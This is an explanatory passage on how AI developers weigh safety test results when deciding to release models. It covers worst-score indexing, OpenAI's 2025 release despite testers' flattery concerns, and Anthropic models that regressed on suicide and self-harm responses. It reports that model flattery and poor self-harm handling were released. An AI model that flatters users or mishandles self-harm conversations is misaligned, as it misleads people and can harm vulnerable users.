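When test results conflict, the NIST index uses the worst one. The meal planner therefore scored 6.30 overall despite good field-testing scores, whereas averaging the three kinds of test would have given 4.16. This rule makes sense for severe harms, because a chatbot that helps a determined attacker is dangerous even if everyone else likes it. But it also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe product, the product has a 14% chance of failing at least one.

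Developers use judgement when deciding whether to release a model despite known concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI let good A/B test results outweigh its testers' concerns about flattery. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm. It released both models after changes to the system prompt on its own chat site, claude.ai, had "largely" dealt with the problem, and it planned to address the problem when training future models.

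That fix helps people who use claude.ai, but it may not help customers of other companies that build on Anthropic's API, because those companies usually write their own instructions. The same issue came up with Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, though it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions on claude.ai improved its responses, so whether the new model was acceptable depended partly on which product Anthropic was judging.

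In each of these cases, the company that developed the model also decided whether the evidence was good enough to release the model. The Princeton researchers used ordinary paid accounts, so they could test ChatGPT's website only after the public had access to it.
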